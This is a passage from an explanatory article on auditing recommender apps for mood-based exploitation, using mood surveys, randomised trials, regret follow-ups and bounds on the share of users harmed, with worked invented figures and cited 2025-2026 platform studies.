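But changing a single input can also raise a false alarm. The corrected linear score was W + 2X − 0.8M, and a low mood (M = 1) raised lingering (X) by 0.4 when the request stayed the same. If the auditor lowers only X by 0.4, the score falls by 0.8 and the correction appears to have failed. If she also changes M from 1 to 0, as would happen in a real change of mood, the score stays the same. Changing one input at a time shows which inputs affect the score, but the auditor has to change them together,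 by realistic amounts, to see whether their effects cancel.

The auditor has to recompute everything that depends on the altered signals. If the app has already added tonight's browsing to a long-term profile, leaving that profile unchanged would hide part of the influence. If the ranking stays the same, that result covers only the signals she thought to change. If the ranking changes, she has learned that the app responds to late browsing, but not that a low mood caused the browsing.

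### Compare moods when the request is the same

The most direct way to connect recommendations to mood is to ask volunteers several times a day, in a short survey, how pleasant and how energetic they feel. Some will answer carelessly, and an answer at six o'clock may be out of date by eleven. People also use scales differently, so it is better to identify an evening of low mood by comparing a person's answers with their usual ones than by using a fixed score.

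The auditor then compares the app's recommendations to each volunteer on low and ordinary evenings when he made the same request. If the app showed him the loan on 10% of his low evenings and 4% of his ordinary ones, something connected with mood is affecting the offer.

Inferring mood from behaviour would cover far more users than a survey, but Hasan and Bunescu caution that moods are hard to detect reliably because they change, depend on context and differ between people. Detection errors can make the influence of mood look much smaller than it is. Suppose a fifth of evenings are low, and a detector recognises 70% of them but wrongly flags 20% of ordinary ones. Fewer than half of the flagged evenings would actually be low. If the app showed the loan 6 percentage points more often on low evenings than on ordinary ones, the measured gap would be only 2.3 points, with the loan shown on 6.8%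 of flagged evenings and 4.5% of the others.

That calculation assumes the detector's mistakes are unrelated to loans. If the detector and the offer system both rely on late-night browsing, flagged evenings will have more loans even when users are not in a low mood, and the gap could be too large instead. The measure of mood has to use signals other than those being tested.

An app can pass this comparison even if unresolved influence remains. The second of the two apps with identical logs would pass, because people with equally strong requests always get the same score. An app would also pass if opposite effects on different users cancelled out. The sample may also be too small to reveal a real difference. If the app shows the loan on 6% of low evenings and 4% of ordinary ones, a comparison of 1,000 evenings of each kind would find a statistically significant difference only a little more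 than half the time.

A failure can also be misleading, because a late shift or an evening of studying can affect both mood and browsing. Random assignment deals with some of these problems by making the company's choice of recommender the only systematic difference between two groups.

### Randomly assign the recommender

In a randomised trial, half of the users get a mood-responsive recommender, which takes an estimate of their mood as an input, and half get a mood-blind one. Because the mood-blind recommender can still react to late-night browsing, the trial measures only what the mood estimate adds. To measure the influence of browsing as well, the company would need a third version without the browsing signals.

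The company should use the same method in both groups to identify low-mood users, before they see any recommendations. Otherwise, a version that cheers people up or upsets them would change who counts as low-mood, and the groups would no longer be comparable.

The two versions also have to learn from separate data. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a randomised field experiment in which a platform ran a temporary campaign meant to promote social good. The recommender learned from what people did during the campaign and changed what it showed them, so engagement stayed higher after the campaign ended. In a mood trial, the mood-blind version could learn from purchases by users of the responsive version and promote the same offers, which would make the two look more alike than they are. If the company kept the data afterwards, the recommender could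 also retain the behaviour the trial was meant to detect.

The test is ethically difficult because the company would be giving people in a low mood a recommender it suspects of exploiting them. It is easiest to justify when the product already responds to mood, because the company can then remove the mood estimate for a random half of users, and nobody is treated worse than before. If the responsive version is new, the company could start with playlists, where a mistake does little harm, and leave out loans and gambling. It could limit the harm from other offers with a spending cap, automatic refunds and a rule for stopping early.

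Participants should also consent while they are in an ordinary mood. Asking for consent will affect the results, since someone who knows that the app may time offers to his mood will be more careful than usual. The company can reduce this effect by telling participants that the trial compares ways of responding to mood, but not which one the app is using on a given evening. The trial would still probably underestimate how much an undisclosed system could sell.

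### Ask again after the mood has passed

A trial that counted only purchases would favour whichever version sold more, so the company also has to find out what buyers later think of their purchases. Research on recommenders usually defines "regret" as what the platform lost by not recommending the best item. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) uses the definition that is relevant here, what the user lost by following the recommendation, and notes that few studies take this approach.

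The next day, the app should ask whether the person is glad it suggested the item and what mood they are in now. It should ask again later if they still feel low or, for a loan, once the first repayment is due. Returns, refunds and cancellations provide a check that doesn't depend on anyone answering, but many people keep things they regret buying, as with the winter coats.

Suppose a trial has 1,000 low-mood users in each group, and everyone who buys the stress-relief course answers the later question. The results are invented:

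| | Mood-blind | Mood-responsive | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases | 20 | 50 | 30 |
| Later regretted | 2 | 29 | 27 |
| Not regretted | 18 | 21 | 3 |

The responsive version led to two and a half times as many purchases, but the sales figures don't show that people regretted 27 of the 30 extra purchases, or 90%. In the same trial, the responsive group played calm playlists 400 more times and later regretted 20 of those plays, or 5%. On these figures, the company should let mood influence recommendations of the playlists but not of the course.

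Because the company assigned the versions at random, and chance could hardly explain 29 regretted purchases against 2, the extra regret is good evidence that the responsive version had an effect. The 90% figure is much less precise because it depends on the small difference between 21 and 18. Its 95% interval runs from about 60% to well over 100%. A figure above 100% would mean that the responsive version reduced the number of purchases people were happy with.

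The ratio also doesn't identify which purchases were extra. The responsive version might have caused 30 purchases and prevented none, or it might have caused 50 and prevented all 20 that the same people would have made with the mood-blind version, perhaps by showing the course at a different moment. "27 of the 30" describes the difference between two groups, so it can't be traced to 27 particular buyers.

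The ratio also doesn't show that mood caused the regret. The course may be so poor that most buyers regret it in any mood. To check this, the company could show the same offer, with the same deadline, to randomly chosen users in an ordinary mood. If 58% of these buyers regret it, as in the responsive group, the problem is the course or the deadline. If only 10% do, emotional vulnerability is a much better explanation.

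Finally, a regret rate doesn't measure how serious the regrets are. A gambling offer with a 5% regret rate could do more harm than the course if that 5% lost their rent money. The company should report how much people lost and how many regretted it, and weigh both against what the satisfied users gained.

### People who don't answer

The example assumed that every buyer answered, which is unlikely. Someone who is ashamed of a purchase or too low to open the app may ignore the question. Suppose 10 of the 29 people with regrets in the responsive group reply, compared with 18 of the 21 without. The regret rate among those who reply would be 10 in 28, or 36%, when the true rate is 58%.

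If distress itself keeps people from replying, the company can't recover the missing answers by weighting the replies, but it can report the range of possible results. With 22 people silent, the number of regrets is between 10 and 32. Refunds and cancellations narrow the range because they cover the silent buyers too. If 15 of the silent buyers cancelled within a week, there were probably far more than 10 regrets.

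The same problem affects the earlier step of finding users in a low mood. People who feel worst may skip the mood question, and the trial would then miss them. A trial of volunteers in a mildly low mood could find little harm and lead the company to release the system to everyone, including people in much deeper distress. It would help to accept a one-tap answer, to treat repeated silence from someone who usually replies as a possible warning sign, and to avoid claiming that the results apply to people the trial didn't reach.

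### Averages that hide a harmed group

The trial can fail to reveal harm even if everyone answers. Suppose 70% of users in each group say the next day that they are glad they got the previous night's recommendations. The responsive version may have made no difference to anyone, or it may have pleased the 30% of users who would otherwise have been dissatisfied and disappointed another 30% who would otherwise have been glad.

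Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, proves that an experiment generally can't determine what fraction of people a change harms, because each person experiences only one version. Kallus, who works at Netflix and Cornell University, instead derives the tightest possible limits on that fraction. For an outcome that is either good or bad, they are

minimum = fall in the share with a good outcome, or zero if it doesn't fall

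maximum = the smaller of (share with a good outcome under the old version) and (share with a bad outcome under the new one)

With 70% glad in each group, the share harmed is between 0 and 30%.

The limits are much tighter when the bad outcome is rare under the old version. In the invented trial, 0.2% of the mood-blind group and 2.9% of the responsive group bought the course and regretted it. Apart from sampling error, the responsive version therefore caused a regretted purchase for between 27 and 29 of every 1,000 users.

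Dividing users into groups by what the company knew about them before the trial can reveal more. Suppose a fifth of them had often cancelled purchases. The responsive version lowers the share who are glad from 70% to 30% in this group and raises it from 70% to 80% among everyone else. The overall figure is still 70%, but we now know that the responsive version harmed at least 8% of all users, which is 40% of a fifth. *Estimation of Treatment Harm Rate via Partitioning* (2025) shows that a single division into two groups, if it is the right one, can give the highest minimum the data can support. Trying hundreds of divisions would produce some alarming results by chance, so the company should choose the groups in advance or confirm the result in a second trial.

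Uneven effects also occur in real experiments. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* cites a large field experiment by Donnelly and colleagues in which consumers benefited substantially more from personalised rankings than from a list of bestsellers, but some gained much more than others.

A recommender has an advantage over a medical trial because it can assign the version again every evening. If the same man gets each version on ten evenings when his mood is low, the company can estimate whether the responsive one is usually bad for him. This works well for playlists but badly for purchases, because someone who regrets buying the course on Monday won't buy it again on Thursday. Repeating an offer to find out who is most susceptible to it would also be hard to defend.

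### What platforms measured in 2025 and 2026

Platforms already survey their users on a large scale. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (January 2026) describes a ranking model for short videos that learns from survey answers as well as likes and watch time. Randomly chosen viewers answer the question "How well does this video match your interests?" on a five-point scale, according to PPC Land's *Meta shifts Facebook Reels beyond engagement metrics with new user survey model* (2026). Social Media Today reports that, according to Meta, before the surveys its recommendations had only a 48.3% alignment with people's true interests.

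Asking viewers how interested they are in a video is better than relying on watch time, but they answer while still in the feed and in the same mood, and they can be interested in videos that make them miserable. A man who has spent an hour on videos about breakups might truthfully rate the next one five out of five and wish the following day that he had seen none of them.

Other work tries to measure satisfaction better than behaviour does, but still uses behaviour as part of the measure. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) trained a video ranker on questionnaire answers and tested it for seven days on 5.1% of a platform's main traffic. Questionnaire satisfaction, watch time and time spent in the app all rose. The paper counts all three as measures of satisfaction and treats longer watch time as a sign of lasting value to users.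 But watch time would also rise if tired people found it harder to stop. The higher questionnaire scores make that less likely on average, but a week is too short to show lasting value, and the average could hide people who were watching against their own wishes.

*Uncertainty as Remedy* (2026) set out to correct bias in such satisfaction data and added its method to two existing rankers, also in seven-day tests. Retention, time in the app, watch time, video views and actions such as likes and comments all improved, and the paper concludes that the system had come closer to users' true satisfaction. But none of these measures records whether users said they were satisfied, so the conclusion assumes, without testing it, that these gains reflect greater satisfaction.

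Meta's internal study of teenagers on Instagram, reported in Reuters' *Instagram shows more ‘eating disorder adjacent’ content to vulnerable teens* (2025), came closer to comparing recommendations across emotional states. Duan (段), summarising the report for the news site cnyes, writes that posts about mature themes, risky behaviour, or violence and suffering made up 27% of what the vulnerable teenagers saw, almost twice the share that the other teenagers saw.

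The study compared different teenagers with one another. Meta could get closer to an answer by surveying the same teenagers repeatedly, comparing their worse weeks with their better ones, and separating posts they had looked for from posts the app had chosen. It could then rerun the ranking without using how long they lingered on posts and see how many of the harmful posts disappeared.
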